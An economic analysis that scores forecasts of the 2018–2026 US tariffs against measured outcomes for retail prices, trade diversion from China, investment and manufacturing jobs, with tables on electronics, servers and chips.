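Shop prices responded faster to tariffs in 2025 than in 2018–2019. Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez tracked 359,104 products at five large American retailers and compared their prices with the trend before March 4, 2025, when the first large tariff increases took effect. By October, imported goods were 6.2 percent above that trend and American-made goods 3.6 percent above it. Pass-through to shoppers reached 24 percent of the applied tariff within seven months, compared with less than 5 percent after a year in the earlier round.

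The average applied tariff on the imported goods in the sample was 23.8 percent, which implies that their prices rose about 5.1 percent relative to other products in the same sector. If the import cost is half the shop price, full pass-through would have raised prices by 11.9 percent, so shoppers paid 43 percent of the tariff cost. With Bai and colleagues' import cost share of 32 percent, full pass-through would have raised prices by 7.6 percent, so shoppers paid two-thirds. The estimated split between shops and shoppers therefore depends heavily on the import cost share, which few researchers have measured.

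As in 2018, pass-through was higher for larger tariffs. It was 24 percent for goods with tariff increases above 15 percent and 15 percent for goods with increases below that.

Prices kept climbing after October. Durante, in *Tariffs Increased Retail Prices of Imports by 7 Percentage Points*, reports that before the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs, retail prices of imports were about 7 percent above their old trend. Hacıoğlu-Hoke, Malladi and Feler (2026), in *The Slow Climb*, found that Chinese goods cost 8.5 percent more in December 2025 than a year earlier, with pass-through of at least 30 percent. Most of the Chinese products in that study are groceries and health and beauty items, so it doesn't cover electronics either.

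Amiti, Heise and Weinstein (2026), in *The Anatomy of Tariff Pass-through into Consumer Prices*, estimate that a 10 percent tariff on all imports would raise the price of consumer goods in general, including American-made ones, by 2.6 percent, a similar pass-through rate of 26 percent. About 1.7 points come directly from more expensive imports. The other 0.9 points come from American producers, who pay more for imported parts and face less competition, and take nine to twelve months to appear. A correct forecast of the full effect would therefore look too high if checked after six months. Tyson (October 2026), in *Tariffs pushed up consumer goods prices by 2.9 percentage points*, reported the New York Fed's estimate of the total effect.

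### Electronics and game consoles in 2025

Cavallo, Llamas and Vazquez estimated how far prices had moved from their earlier trend by October 1, 2025. Their estimates for technology goods show little sign of the tariffs.

| Category | All goods | Imported goods |
|---|---|---|
| Photographic and optical equipment | +8.9% | +8.4% |
| Games, toys and hobbies | +1.3% | 0.0% |
| Telephones | −0.3% | +0.2% |
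| Sound and picture equipment | −1.2% | −3.4% |
| Computers and other information processing equipment | −10.1% | −11.7% |
| All categories | +5.1% | +6.2% |

The April 2025 exemptions are the main reason, since they left shops with little extra cost to pass on for phones and computers. Prices for photographic equipment, which was not exempt, rose by more than the average for all goods.

The estimated fall in computer prices depends on extending a trend from only five months, including the holiday sales, when electronics prices drop and then recover. That is risky for goods whose prices depend on launch dates and discounts, so the fall should not be read as an effect of the tariffs. The figure does rule out a rise anywhere near the 46 percent that CTA had forecast for laptops in 2024, but that forecast assumed tariffs that laptops never faced.

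Game consoles, which were not exempt either, were a better test. Their category also includes toys and hobby goods, so its 1.3 percent rise is a poor measure of console prices. Console list prices rose much more. Microsoft raised the American price of its Xbox Series X from $500 to $600 in May 2025, and Sony raised the price of the standard PlayStation 5 from $500 to $550 that August.

CTA had forecast that a 70 percent tariff on consoles from China would raise console prices by 40 percent. Scaled down to the 30 percent rate that applied from mid-May, the forecast is a rise of roughly 17 percent, between Sony's actual increase of 10 percent and Microsoft's of 20 percent. This is weak evidence at best that the forecast was accurate. Microsoft raised prices in other countries at the same time, so the tariff can't explain its whole increase. But both consoles were almost five years old, and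 earlier generations had usually become cheaper by that age, so the rise in list prices may understate the tariff's effect.

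## Predicting where imports would come from instead

The tariffs gave importers a reason to switch from Chinese suppliers to suppliers elsewhere. In February 2019, UNCTAD forecast that Chinese firms would keep 12 percent of the taxed trade. That November, Alessandro Nicita, the UNCTAD economist who prepared the forecast, used imports from the first half of the year and found that they had kept about 73 percent.

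### UNCTAD's forecast

UNCTAD's *Key Statistics and Trends in Trade Policy 2018* (2019) covers the roughly $250 billion of Chinese goods on Lists 1 to 3. It assumes a 25 percent tariff on all of them, although List 3 was then at 10 percent and due to rise on March 1.

Like GSIM, the method uses elasticities of substitution, demand and supply, which UNCTAD took from published studies. These elasticities determine how much trade moves to other countries, stays with China or disappears, and which countries gain the diverted trade. Of $33 billion of trade in general machinery, for example, $27 billion would move to other countries, $4 billion would stay with Chinese firms and $2 billion would disappear.

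Across all the goods, 82 percent of the trade was forecast to be diverted to other countries, 12 percent kept by China and 6 percent lost. The press summary, UNCTAD's *Trade wars* (2019), describes the 6 percent as captured by American firms. In the full report, that 6 percent also includes purchases Americans would give up as prices rose, so the forecast gain for American producers was less than $15 billion.

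UNCTAD named the papers that supplied the elasticities but did not print the values or the formula. It also gave no date by which the trade would move. Elsewhere in the report, it warned that firms might move little production if they thought the tariffs were temporary, because moving is expensive, but it did not attach this caveat to the 82 percent figure. Firms had some reason to think the tariffs were temporary, since Washington and Beijing were still negotiating in early 2019.

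### What Nicita measured

Imports from China of the taxed goods fell from about $130 billion in the first half of 2018 to $95 billion in the first half of 2019. To check that the tariffs caused the fall, Nicita ran a regression for each quarter on about 6,000 products:

change in imports from China = tariff effect + change common to the product group + change linked to imports from elsewhere + error

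The product groups are narrow. For example, phones and routers share a group, and only routers faced a new tariff in early 2019. Comparing goods within a group controls for anything that affected the whole group, such as a weak year for telecoms spending. The table shows the estimated tariff effect, measured against the same quarter a year earlier.

| Quarter | Lists 1 and 2 | List 3 |
|---|---|---|
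| Q3 2018 | −22% | No clear effect |
| Q4 2018 | −39% | No clear effect |
| Q1 2019 | −37% | −20% |
| Q2 2019 | −49% | −29% |

The comparison goods were also somewhat affected. Imports of untaxed Chinese goods rose in the second quarter of 2019, and Nicita suggests that importers were stockpiling before the next tariff list, that Chinese exporters were pushing untaxed products, or that some firms were mislabelling taxed goods as untaxed. Each of these would make the tariff effect look larger than it was. Front-loading of List 3 goods in 2018 probably also lowered imports in early 2019.

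He then estimated in two ways how much of the loss other countries had picked up. The first was an accounting method in which he compared, for each product, the rise in imports from other countries with the fall in imports from China, counting the rise only up to the size of the fall. By this method, other countries replaced $21 billion of the $35 billion, or 62 percent.

The second is another regression, which relates the change in imports from other countries to the change in imports from China and allows that relationship to differ for taxed goods. In the second quarter of 2019, each dollar drop in imports from China was associated with a rise in imports from other countries of 48 cents for Lists 1 and 2 and 33 cents for List 3. The accounting figure is higher probably because it counts all the growth in other countries' sales as an effect of the tariffs, including growth that would have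 happened anyway.

### A fair comparison

| | Kept by China | Diverted to other countries | Lost to trade | Diverted share of what China lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, February 2019 | 12% | 82% | 6% | 93% |
| Measured, first half of 2019 | 73% | 16% | 10% | 62% |

The forecast assumed a 25 percent tariff throughout, but the tariff on List 3 goods was 10 percent for nearly all of that half-year. Lists 1 and 2 made up about a fifth of the trade, so the average tariff was about 13 percent.

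One way to adjust the forecast is to assume curved demand, with a constant elasticity:

share kept = (1 + tariff)^(−elasticity)

If China keeps 12 percent of its trade at a 25 percent tariff, the implied elasticity is 9.5. With that elasticity and a 10 percent tariff on List 3, China would keep 40 percent of List 3 trade and 35 percent of all the taxed trade. If losses instead rise in proportion to the tariff, China would keep 65 percent of List 3 trade and 54 percent of the total. The wrong tariff rate therefore explains between 23 and 42 points of the 61-point gap, depending on which assumption holds.

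Lists 1 and 2 can be compared with the forecast without adjustment because their tariff was 25 percent from the start. In the second quarter of 2019, China kept 51 to 55 percent of that trade, still about 40 percentage points more than forecast.

The gap had not closed three years later. *Is US Trade Policy Reshaping Global Supply Chains?* (Freund, Mattoo and colleagues, 2023) found that imports of taxed goods from China were 12.5 percent lower in 2022 than in 2017, while total imports of taxed goods were 32 percent higher. Imports from China were therefore 66 percent of what they would have been if they had grown as fast as the total. This figure includes List 4A goods, which faced only a 7.5 percent tariff, and the pandemic raised demand for many Chinese products. Even so, 66 percent is far above 12 percent.

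The larger mistake was therefore in predicting the response to the tariff. A 27 percent fall at an average tariff of 13 percent implies an elasticity of about 2.6, and the results for Lists 1 and 2 imply 2.7 to 3.0. In the two-supplier television example, the elasticity of Chinese sales was 2.8. Raising it to 9.5 would require a substitution elasticity of about 11, more than twice the top of the range in UNCTAD's own modelling handbook.

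The inputs may have been reasonable and the arithmetic wrong. If UNCTAD multiplied an elasticity of 3.5 by the 25 percent tariff, it would get a loss of 88 percent, which matches its forecast. With curved demand and the same elasticity, China would have kept 66 percent at the rates actually in force, close to the measured 73 percent. Without UNCTAD's values and formula, we can't tell whether the inputs or the arithmetic caused the error.

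The second gap, in the share of China's lost sales diverted to other countries, has a different cause. That share depends more on time than on the tariff rate, because other countries need spare factories, ports and buyers before they can replace a large supplier. For List 3, the replacement rate in Nicita's regression rose from zero in late 2018 to 29 cents and then 33 cents per dollar in the next two quarters. The tariff rate hardly changes the share. In the television example, Mexico picks up 30 percent of the lost Chinese sales at a 10 percent tariff and 33 percent at 25 percent.

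According to Freund and colleagues, total imports showed no shortfall by 2022 even in the goods where China's sales had fallen fastest, so other countries had apparently made up the whole loss. The entire 31-point difference could therefore be due to the passage of time, and UNCTAD's 93 percent may have been about right as a forecast for several years ahead. UNCTAD was also right that little of the trade would go to American producers, as Freund and colleagues found no consistent sign of production returning to the United States.

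### Computer parts and the countries that gained

The forecast did best on computers and their parts, which trade statistics call office machinery. Taxed imports from China in this sector fell by 65 percent, to 35 percent of their earlier level. The forecast's elasticity of 9.5 implies a fall to 12 percent with a 25 percent tariff and to 40 percent with a 10 percent tariff, so the result is within that range. Taxed imports of communication equipment fell by about 30 percent.

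| Sector, first half of 2019 | Lost by China | Picked up by other countries | Largest gainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office machinery | $9.9bn | $4.3bn (44%) | Taiwan, $2.8bn |
| Communication equipment | $5.5bn | $2.1bn (39%) | Vietnam, $1.1bn |
| Electrical machinery | $3.6bn | $2.5bn (69%) | Mexico, $0.9bn |
| Other machinery | $3.3bn | $3.2bn (97%) | Japan, $1.0bn |
| All taxed goods | $34.6bn | $21.4bn (62%) | Taiwan, $4.2bn |

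Imports from China had the largest losses in office machinery and communication equipment, and other countries replaced less than half of what was lost. Nicita attributes this to China's dominance in both sectors, which left few suppliers elsewhere with room to expand. A forecaster who assumed the same diversion rate for every sector would have overestimated diversion in technology and underestimated it in ordinary machinery.

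UNCTAD also misjudged which economies would gain the most. It expected the European Union to come first, gaining $50 billion, or about a quarter of the diverted Chinese trade, but the EU's measured share was an eighth. Taiwan, the largest actual gainer, was ninth in UNCTAD's ranking and Vietnam tenth, behind Brazil and Australia, although that ranking also counted gains from China's tariffs on American goods.

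Errors like this are hard to avoid with standard elasticities. Fajgelbaum, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *The US-China Trade War and Global Reallocations*, compared exports of 5,203 products from the 50 largest exporters, excluding oil producers, before and after the tariffs. The average country's exports of taxed products grew 6.5 percent more than its exports of untaxed ones, with a standard deviation across countries of 6.1 points. If every country had responded to the tariffs in the same way, the standard deviation would have been only 1.4 points. Differences in how strongly each country responded explained about 80 percent of the variation, much more than differences in what countries made before the trade war.

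Fajgelbaum and colleagues also found that the average country sold more of the taxed goods both to the United States and to the rest of the world. A model with fixed capacity predicts lower sales outside the United States, since a Thai factory that wins American orders has less left for Europe. They explain the result with falling unit costs. As the factory produces more, it makes each unit more cheaply and becomes more competitive everywhere. Mexico and Thailand fit this pattern. Colombia and Ukraine also seem to have falling costs but gained little, because their exports tend to be bought alongside Chinese or American goods instead of replacing them.

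### Early and late moves

Alfaro and Chor (2025), in *An Anatomy of the Great Reallocation in US Supply Chain Trade*, tracked the shift over a longer period than Nicita could. The table shows the change in each country's share of all US imports, in percentage points.

| | 2017–2020 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | −3.04 | −4.40 |
| Vietnam | +1.43 | +0.57 |
| Taiwan | +0.78 | +0.84 |
| Mexico | +0.51 | +1.95 |

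Vietnam gained early, partly by selling Americans products it had not sold them before. Mexico gained later, mostly by selling more of what it already exported.

The kinds of goods that left China also changed. Up to 2020, China's share of imports fell about 3 points more for a product with a 10-point higher tariff. From 2021 to 2024, the size of the tariff no longer predicted which products moved. The decline spread to goods made to a buyer's specification and goods whose buyers rarely change suppliers. Alfaro and Chor describe this as the end of a "wait and see" period, in which firms put off expensive moves until they were convinced the tariffs would last. Multiplying a tariff rate by a single elasticity can therefore describe only the shift up to 2020.

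Firms shifted imports away from China faster in 2025 than they had during the first trade war. China's share of US imports fell from 21 percent in 2017 to 13 percent in 2024, and then to 9 percent in the first eight months of 2025, according to NBER's *Reallocation of Global Supply Chains* (2026), a digest of Alfaro and Chor's work. They suggest that firms could switch at short notice because they had already paid to find and plan alternatives during the first trade war. An elasticity estimated from the first half of 2019 would therefore have been too low for 2025, and the response to the next tariff will depend on how much importers have prepared.

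### Computers, phones and chips up to 2026

Laptops, phones, routers and computer parts are among the ten products with the largest falls in imports from China between 2017 and 2024, even though laptops and phones never faced the Section 301 tariffs. A model that starts from the tariff rate would have forecast no diversion for either. Firms may have left China because of the threatened List 4B tariffs, to follow their parts suppliers, or for reasons unrelated to tariffs.

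The move took years. Chinese computer exports to the United States peaked at $61.3 billion in 2021, three years after the first tariffs, according to Opportimes (2026), using Commerce Department data. The category includes servers, laptops and accessories such as keyboards. By 2025, China was the fifth-largest supplier:

| Supplier of US computer imports, 2025 | Value |
|---|---|
| Mexico | $89.9bn |
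| Taiwan | $85.5bn |
| Vietnam | $33.8bn |
| Thailand | $20.8bn |
| China | Less than $20.8bn |
| All countries | $251.0bn |

China's sales had therefore fallen by at least two-thirds from their peak. Its share fell even more because the market grew by 79 percent in 2025 alone, mostly in goods that China wasn't supplying. China's share of American computer purchases fell from 60.4 percent in 2017 to 2 percent in the first half of 2026, according to the Mexican bank Grupo Financiero Banamex, as reported in Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*.

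Much of that growth came from servers for artificial intelligence, which were barely traded when UNCTAD made its forecast. Taiwan supplied 36 percent of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5 percent, though Mexico was ahead in the second quarter. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Wistron and Inventec assemble servers in Mexico, while design and coordination stay in Asia. A forecast that treated the two countries as rivals would not have reflected how often orders won by Mexico go to Taiwanese companies.

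US laptop imports seem to have shifted away from China later than server imports, as China still supplied 79 percent of imported laptops and tablets in 2023. Laptops are probably a large part of what Vietnam now sells to the US. The data vendor TradeInt, in *What are the US top import products in Q1 2026?*, names Mexico, Vietnam and India as the main suppliers of the $39.9 billion of phones and network equipment imported that quarter.

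Sourcing of other consumer electronics has shifted less. Shipping records in the Journal of Commerce's *Importers & Exporters Top 100 2026* (2026) show that China's share fell from 56.6 percent in 2020 to 40.7 percent in 2025, while Vietnam's rose from 10.1 to 18.1 percent.

Chips and servers also explain why Taiwan overtook China in total goods supplied to the United States. In December 2025, the United States imported $24.7 billion from Taiwan and $21.1 billion from China, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Imports More From Taiwan Than China for First Time in Decades* (2026). Taiwan's chip and computer exports would probably have boomed without any tariff, so they are poor evidence of whether tariff forecasts were accurate.

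### Chinese goods that arrive by another route

Customs records assign a product to the country where it was last substantially made, which can make China's loss look larger than it is. Suppose the $112 Vietnamese device from the earlier example contains $60 of parts from Shenzhen. In import statistics, China loses $100 and Vietnam gains $112, but Chinese firms lose only $40 of sales.

Countries with closer ties to Chinese industry gained the most. Freund and colleagues measured each country's two-way trade with China within the same industry. In products that China was leaving, countries near the top of that scale increased their exports to the United States about 3 percentage points faster than countries near the bottom, and 4.5 points faster in strategic goods such as advanced electronics. China's share of Vietnam's imports reached about 40 percent by 2022.

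Vietnamese factories can legally use Chinese parts, but relabelling a finished Chinese product as Vietnamese is illegal and much harder to measure. In *The China Wash*, Freund (2025) looked for taxed products in which a country was buying more from China and selling more to the United States, while China kept gaining ground in the rest of the world. The last condition helps rule out countries that had become better manufacturers, since they would be winning customers elsewhere too. By this test, rerouted goods peaked at 7.5 percent of Vietnam's exports to the United States in 2020, with solar panels the largest item, and stayed below 1.5 percent of Mexico's.

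Estimates of how much Chinese trade was rerouted through Vietnam depend heavily on the method. Freund cites a study by Iyoha and co-authors that counted goods entering Vietnam from China and leaving for the United States within the same quarter. Matching by product gave 16.1 percent of trade in 2021, but this includes Chinese goods that Vietnamese people bought. Matching by both product and firm gave 1.8 percent, but this misses goods that passed between two firms on the way.

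The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) collects five estimates of transshipment for more than 40 countries, ranging from about $40 billion to $303 billion a year. The White House was arguing for stricter customs enforcement, but it concedes that the estimates use different definitions and that some of the shift is legitimate. The top figure measures trade that might be exposed to rerouting, not fraud. The lower figures are more plausible. Tariff gaps between countries have been larger since 2025, so exporters have more reason to cheat than they did in the period Freund's data covers.

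Rerouting matters less for forecasting prices than for forecasting China's losses. An importer who buys a device rerouted through another country avoids the tariff but pays for the extra shipping and handling. If customs officers start enforcing the rules, the importer owes the full tariff, which a forecast based on the other country's rate would not include.

### What the new suppliers charged

The example of a $112 Vietnamese device replacing a $100 Chinese one is roughly realistic. For products where China's share of US imports fell by 5 percentage points between 2017 and 2022, average import prices tended to be about 10 percent higher from Vietnam and 3 percent higher from Mexico. These prices are unit values, so part of the rise may come from Vietnam selling better models. Part may also come from buyers competing for the same few factories, and a forecaster can't separate the two using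 customs records.

The same thing seems to have happened in 2025. *Trade Policy Uncertainty and Supply Chain Disruptions* (Li, Wang and Park, 2026) found that after the April 2025 announcement, American firms moved orders to countries with less tariff uncertainty. Import prices rose, and total imports did not change significantly.

Price forecasts that hold other countries' prices fixed leave out this cost. In the two-supplier television example, a 25 percent tariff on Chinese sets raises the category price by 3.8 percent if Mexican factories keep their prices unchanged, and by 6.5 percent if they raise them by 3 percent. People who were already buying Mexican televisions pay most of the extra cost, and none of it appears in tariff revenue.

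## Predicting investment and domestic production

Supporters of the tariffs expected some of the factories leaving China to move to the United States. Critics expected American firms to invest less because the tariffs made equipment more expensive and nobody knew how long they would last.

### Two forecasts from 2019

The Coalition for a Prosperous America (2019), or CPA, a group that represents domestic producers, forecast the effects of a permanent 25 percent tariff on all Chinese goods. In *CPA Study Shows Across-the-Board China Tariff Would Boost US Economy*, published on May 15, 2019, its economists Ferry and Byers predicted that by 2024 the United States would have 721,000 more jobs, including 192,416 in manufacturing. They also predicted that production worth $69 billion a year would have moved from China to the United States, and another $228 billion to other countries.

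They first estimated how much production would leave China in each of 156 industries and where it would go, using industry sources and published comparisons of manufacturing costs. They then fed these estimates into a general-equilibrium model of the US economy to forecast jobs, so the amount of production returning to the US was an input to the jobs forecast.

The forecast $125 billion gain in output is much larger than the $69 billion of returning production. Part of the difference comes from cheaper imports. Ferry and Byers calculated that production would move to countries with lower costs than China, cutting the average cost of imports by 4.6 percent. Import prices from Vietnam and Mexico later rose. In July, CPA raised its forecast to 1.05 million jobs by assuming that the government would spend the tariff revenue (Nash-Hoff 2019, *CPA Report Shows Higher China Tariffs Could Increase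 U.S. Jobs and GDP*).

The Congressional Budget Office forecast the opposite that August. Fried (2019), in *The Effects of Tariffs and Trade Barriers in CBO's Projections*, explains that the office assumed the tariffs then in force would last until 2029. It expected them to lower American output by 0.3 percent in 2020, but by only 0.1 percent in 2029 because firms would gradually rearrange their supply chains. The office also expected private investment to be 1.3 percent lower, according to The Daily Signal's *The Proof Is In*. It counted some gains, including more purchases of American goods, but expected more expensive equipment, uncertainty and foreign retaliation to outweigh them.

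Both forecasts appeared after the tariff on Lists 1 to 3 had reached 25 percent, but their predictions for 2020 and later were made before the outcomes.

### How uncertainty delays a factory

The two forecasts differ partly because Ferry and Byers assumed a permanent tariff, while the Budget Office allowed for firms' doubts about future trade policy. Suppose a factory costs $100 million. It will earn $130 million over its life if the tariff stays and $80 million if the government withdraws it. The firm can build now, or wait a year to find out and lose $5 million of profit by starting late. If p is the probability that the tariff stays:

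gain from building now = p × $30m − (1 − p) × $20m

gain from waiting = p × $25m

If the tariff is 50 percent likely to stay, building now gains $5 million on average and waiting gains $12.5 million, so the firm waits. Building now is better only if the firm thinks the tariff is more than 80 percent likely to stay. The same tariff can therefore attract a factory or delay it, depending on how likely managers think the tariff is to last. Ferry and Byers acknowledged that production would move faster if business leaders thought the tariffs were permanent. Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues note in *Does Trade Policy Uncertainty Affect Global Economic Activity?* (2019) that uncertainty can also delay hiring.

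### Measured effects on investment

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and two university economists asked firms how the tariffs had changed their plans. In *Are Tariff Worries Cutting into Business Investment?* (2018), they reported only a small effect so far but warned that it "could easily grow". Six months later, they had enough answers to estimate its size, weighting firms by size and subtracting increases in investment from cuts. In *Tariff Worries and US Business Investment, Take Two* (2019), they estimated that trade tensions lowered private investment in 2018 by 1.2 percent, or $32.5 billion. Manufacturers accounted for $22 billion of that, a 4.2 percent cut in their own investment.

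According to CFN's *U.S. Firms Pull Back on Investment* (2019), the effect on investment grew in the first half of 2019, when 12 percent of firms cut or delayed spending because of trade tensions, twice the share of a year earlier. The loss in that period was about $40 billion, or 3 percent of investment. These figures depend on managers knowing what they would have spent without the tariffs. They could also miss firms that invested less because their customers were struggling, if managers didn't connect the weak sales with trade policy.

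Caldara, Iacoviello and colleagues (2019), in *The economic effects of trade policy uncertainty*, measured uncertainty in three ways, using newspaper coverage, companies' calls with investors and tariff rates rather than managers' survey answers. They then studied how investment changed when uncertainty rose, and concluded that trade-policy uncertainty lowered US investment by about 1.5 percent in 2018. That is close to the survey's estimate of 1.2 percent, although the survey estimate also includes the direct cost of the tariffs.

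Both results support the Budget Office's forecast of a small fall in investment. Its 1.3 percent figure was for 2020, when the pandemic also cut investment, so nobody can check it directly.

Estimates based on share prices are much gloomier. Amiti, Kong and Weinstein (2021), in *Trade Protection, Stock-Market Returns, and Welfare*, found that American share prices fell by a total of 12.9 percent, or $3.7 trillion, over the three-day periods around the tariff announcements. After removing the effects of other economic news, they attributed 11.9 percentage points to the trade war. Most of that came from changes that affected all firms, such as greater uncertainty, rather than from firms' own dealings with China.

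They then used a theory that links share prices to productivity and wages, and inferred that investors expected the trade war to lower American welfare by 7.8 percent in the long run. A conventional estimate, which counts only the distortion from taxing some goods and not others, is a loss of 0.4 percent of output. Because the 7.8 percent figure is itself a forecast, it can't confirm the forecasts of lower investment. It also depends on which announcements the economists include. An earlier version of the paper put the fall in share prices at 6 percent and predicted that listed firms' investment growth would be 1.9 percentage points lower by the end of 2020.

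### Jobs

Three days before the metals tariffs began in March 2018, Ferry forecast that they would cause a net loss of 411 jobs nationwide, a figure that Baughman cited to Congress. In June, after other countries had begun to retaliate, Trade Partnership Worldwide forecast a loss of about 400,000 jobs.

In *Why Economic Forecasts of the Effects of Trade Action Are Consistently Wrong* (2019), CPA economists Ferry and Byers dismissed the larger forecast, of 400,000 lost jobs, because the economy added 2.68 million jobs in 2018. But the forecast would have been exactly right if the economy would have added 3.08 million jobs without the tariffs. Ferry and Byers have a stronger case when they complain that politicians and journalists quote such figures as if total employment were going to fall.

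The best test of the effect on factory jobs is by Flaaen and Pierce (2019), in *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018-2019 Tariffs*. The two Federal Reserve economists measured each manufacturing industry's exposure to three things: protection from imports, dearer parts and materials, and foreign retaliation. They then compared a heavily exposed industry, at the 75th percentile, with a lightly exposed one, at the 25th. National Review's *Fed Study* (2019) quotes the results:

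| Effect of the tariffs | Employment in heavily exposed industries, relative to lightly exposed ones |
|---|---|
| Protection from imports | +0.3% |
| Dearer parts and materials | −1.1% |
| Foreign retaliation | −0.7% |
| All three (rounded) | −1.4% |

Protection created jobs, as supporters of the tariffs had predicted, but the other two effects destroyed more. Producer prices in the heavily exposed industries rose 4.1 percent relative to other industries. In a later version of the paper, Flaaen and colleagues found that unemployment rose in the counties most exposed to the tariffs, relative to other counties.

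The 1.4 percent estimate can't give a national total for lost manufacturing jobs, because it compares industries with one another and leaves out anything that affected all of them. Multiplying it by the 12.8 million manufacturing jobs of 2019 to get a loss of about 180,000 would therefore be a misuse of the estimate.

The prediction that tariffs would bring factories back was most clearly right for washing machines. Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot estimated that the 2018 tariffs created about 1,800 American jobs, as Samsung and LG opened plants in the United States. Higher washer and dryer prices cost shoppers roughly $800,000 a year for each job, after subtracting the tariff revenue. Both companies had announced their plants in 2017, so the threat of a tariff probably mattered as much as the tariff itself.

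### The Trade Commission's study of chips and computers

In 2023 the US International Trade Commission, which analyses trade for Congress, published the most detailed official study of the tariffs' effects on American industries. Its findings on imports from China come from two methods, only one of which measures what actually happened.

For *Economic Impact of Section 232 and 301 Tariffs on U.S. Industries* (2023), USITC economists compared monthly import records for taxed and untaxed goods. They report that importers paid nearly the whole tariff, and that each 1 percent of tariff lowered imports of the taxed Chinese goods by about 2 percent. They then built a partial-equilibrium model for each of ten industries to estimate what American prices and output would have been without the China tariffs. The table gives the estimates for 2021, with the actual change in the last row.

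| | Semiconductors and other electronic components | Computer equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Average added tariff on Chinese goods, 2020 | 25.0% | 1.9% |
| Imports from China, including the tariff | −72.3% | −5.3% |
| Imports from other countries | +32.2% | +6.0% |
| Average price in the United States | +4.1% | +0.8% |
| Price of American-made goods | +3.1% | +0.6% |
| Value of American output | +6.4% | +1.2% |
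| Actual change in American output, 2017–2021 | +18.7% | +16.8% |

The summary puts the 2021 gain in semiconductor output at "nearly 8 percent," but the detailed tables show 7.8 percent for 2020 and 6.4 percent for 2021. The category also includes circuit assemblies and solar cells, so the 72.3 percent fall covers more than chips.

About half of the 6.4 percent increase in the value of output comes from higher prices. If American firms' prices rose by 3.1 percent, the quantity they produced rose by only about 3.2 percent. In all ten industries, the value of output rises by about twice as much as the price, so a 1 percent higher price brings about 1 percent more production. This appears to be one assumption applied to every industry rather than a separate estimate for each. It may overstate the increase in chip production in 2021, when a global shortage left many factories with little room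 to produce more.

By contrast, the model probably understates the effect on computers. The 1.9 percent tariff is a simple average across product codes, and the model's price rise for Chinese computer equipment in 2020 is also 1.9 percent. But the taxed products made up $16.1 billion of the $54.7 billion of computer equipment imported from China each year before the tariffs. If they all paid 25 percent, the average weighted by value would be about 7 percent. Exclusions and lower rates on some goods would reduce that, but probably not to 1.9 percent.

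Other assumptions limit what the study can show about investment. The models treat each year separately, hold the prices of imports from other countries fixed and leave out new factories. They also leave out the firms that buy the taxed goods, so the results don't include losses such as those of an American server maker that pays more for circuit boards.

The Commission did include such buyers in its separate model of the metals tariffs. Steel and aluminium output rose by an average of $2.8 billion a year, while output in 33 industries that use the metals fell by $3.4 billion, according to York's *USITC Report Highlights Trade-Offs of Using Tariffs*. At roughly $500,000 of output per factory worker, the net loss of $0.6 billion equals little more than 1,000 jobs. That is far closer to Ferry's 411 than to Trade Partnership Worldwide's 400,000, although the larger forecast also counted retaliation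 and effects on the rest of the economy.

CSIS's *Changing the Conversation*, a commentary by the trade specialist William Reinsch, concludes that economists correctly predicted the direction of the changes but that some overestimated their size. That is a fair reading for imports and border prices, but predicting the right direction for domestic output is little evidence of accuracy, because any model of this kind will show a tariff raising the protected industry's output. Reinsch also notes that American steel mills were using about 74 percent of their capacity, short of Trump's target of 80 percent.

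### Foxconn in Wisconsin

In July 2017 Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, announced a factory in Wisconsin to make large screens for televisions. The state offered about $3 billion in subsidies.

| | Spending | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Foxconn's plan, July 2017 | $10bn | 13,000 |
| Spending and jobs the state credited at the end of 2020 | $266m | 579 |
| Revised contract, April 2021 | $672m | 1,454 |

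By the end of 2020, Foxconn had delivered less than 5 percent of the jobs and less than 3 percent of the spending it had promised. It had also dropped the large-screen plant. In early 2019, an executive said the United States couldn't compete in making televisions because wages were too high.

Foxconn's shortfall is weak evidence either way on whether the tariffs brought factories home. The company made its promise before the first tariff, in return for subsidies. The tariff on Chinese televisions came more than two years after that promise and did not apply to sets from Mexico. The project is also unlikely to be typical, since it is famous for falling so far short. The size of the shortfall depends on when it is measured, because Foxconn later made servers at the site and in November 2025 agreed to spend another $569 million and add nearly 1,400 jobs there.

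The answer depends on which company is examined. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, announced a $12 billion plant in Arizona in May 2020 and had raised its planned investment in the state to $165 billion by March 2025.

### Why investment is harder to forecast than prices

Importers paid the tariff in the month it began, so economists could test a price forecast within a year, but factories take years to plan and build. Ferry and Byers forecast that only $2.7 billion of production would return by 2021, about 4 percent of the total they expected for 2024. Data from the first two years could hardly have contradicted that forecast, and by the time the expected gains became large, other events had changed American investment.

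The first of these was the pandemic, which closed factories in 2020 and then raised demand for computers. The resulting shortages gave firms a reason to shorten their supply chains regardless of the tariff rate.

The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for chip manufacturing and a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip plants, which ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* urges Congress to extend. Spending on factory construction in the United States then roughly doubled within two years, led by electronics plants. Someone comparing 2018 with 2024 could easily credit the tariffs with that increase. The causes are hard to separate even for a single company such as TSMC, which raised its Arizona budget from $12 billion to $40 billion four months after the CHIPS Act, and to $165 billion while Trump was threatening tariffs on foreign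 chips. The 2018 tariffs applied to Chinese chips, not to the ones TSMC makes in Taiwan.

Governments can also withdraw a tariff before a factory opens. In early 2026 the Budget Office forecast that uncertainty would keep business investment lower through 2027, according to Quartz. By March, after the Supreme Court's ruling on the 2025 tariffs, the office's director, Phillip Swagel, said that their end "dampens those effects" (Fortune, 2026). Replacement tariffs soon followed, so a company planning a factory that spring could not rely on either the old rates or their removal.

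Surveys of firms' intentions are quicker to produce, but they are forecasts too. In April 2025, 45 percent of nearly 1,000 executives expected policy uncertainty to make them cut investment over the next six months, and 40 percent expected to cut hiring, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Uncertainty over Trade Policy Will Cut Hiring and Investment, Say Business Execs* (2025). The question also covered taxes, government spending, interest rates and regulation, so the answers don't isolate the effect of tariffs.

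### Which forecasts the evidence can score

| Prediction | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs and uncertainty would lower investment slightly | Losses of 1.2% to 1.5% in 2018 and about 3% in early 2019 | Supported for 2018 and 2019; untestable for 2020 |
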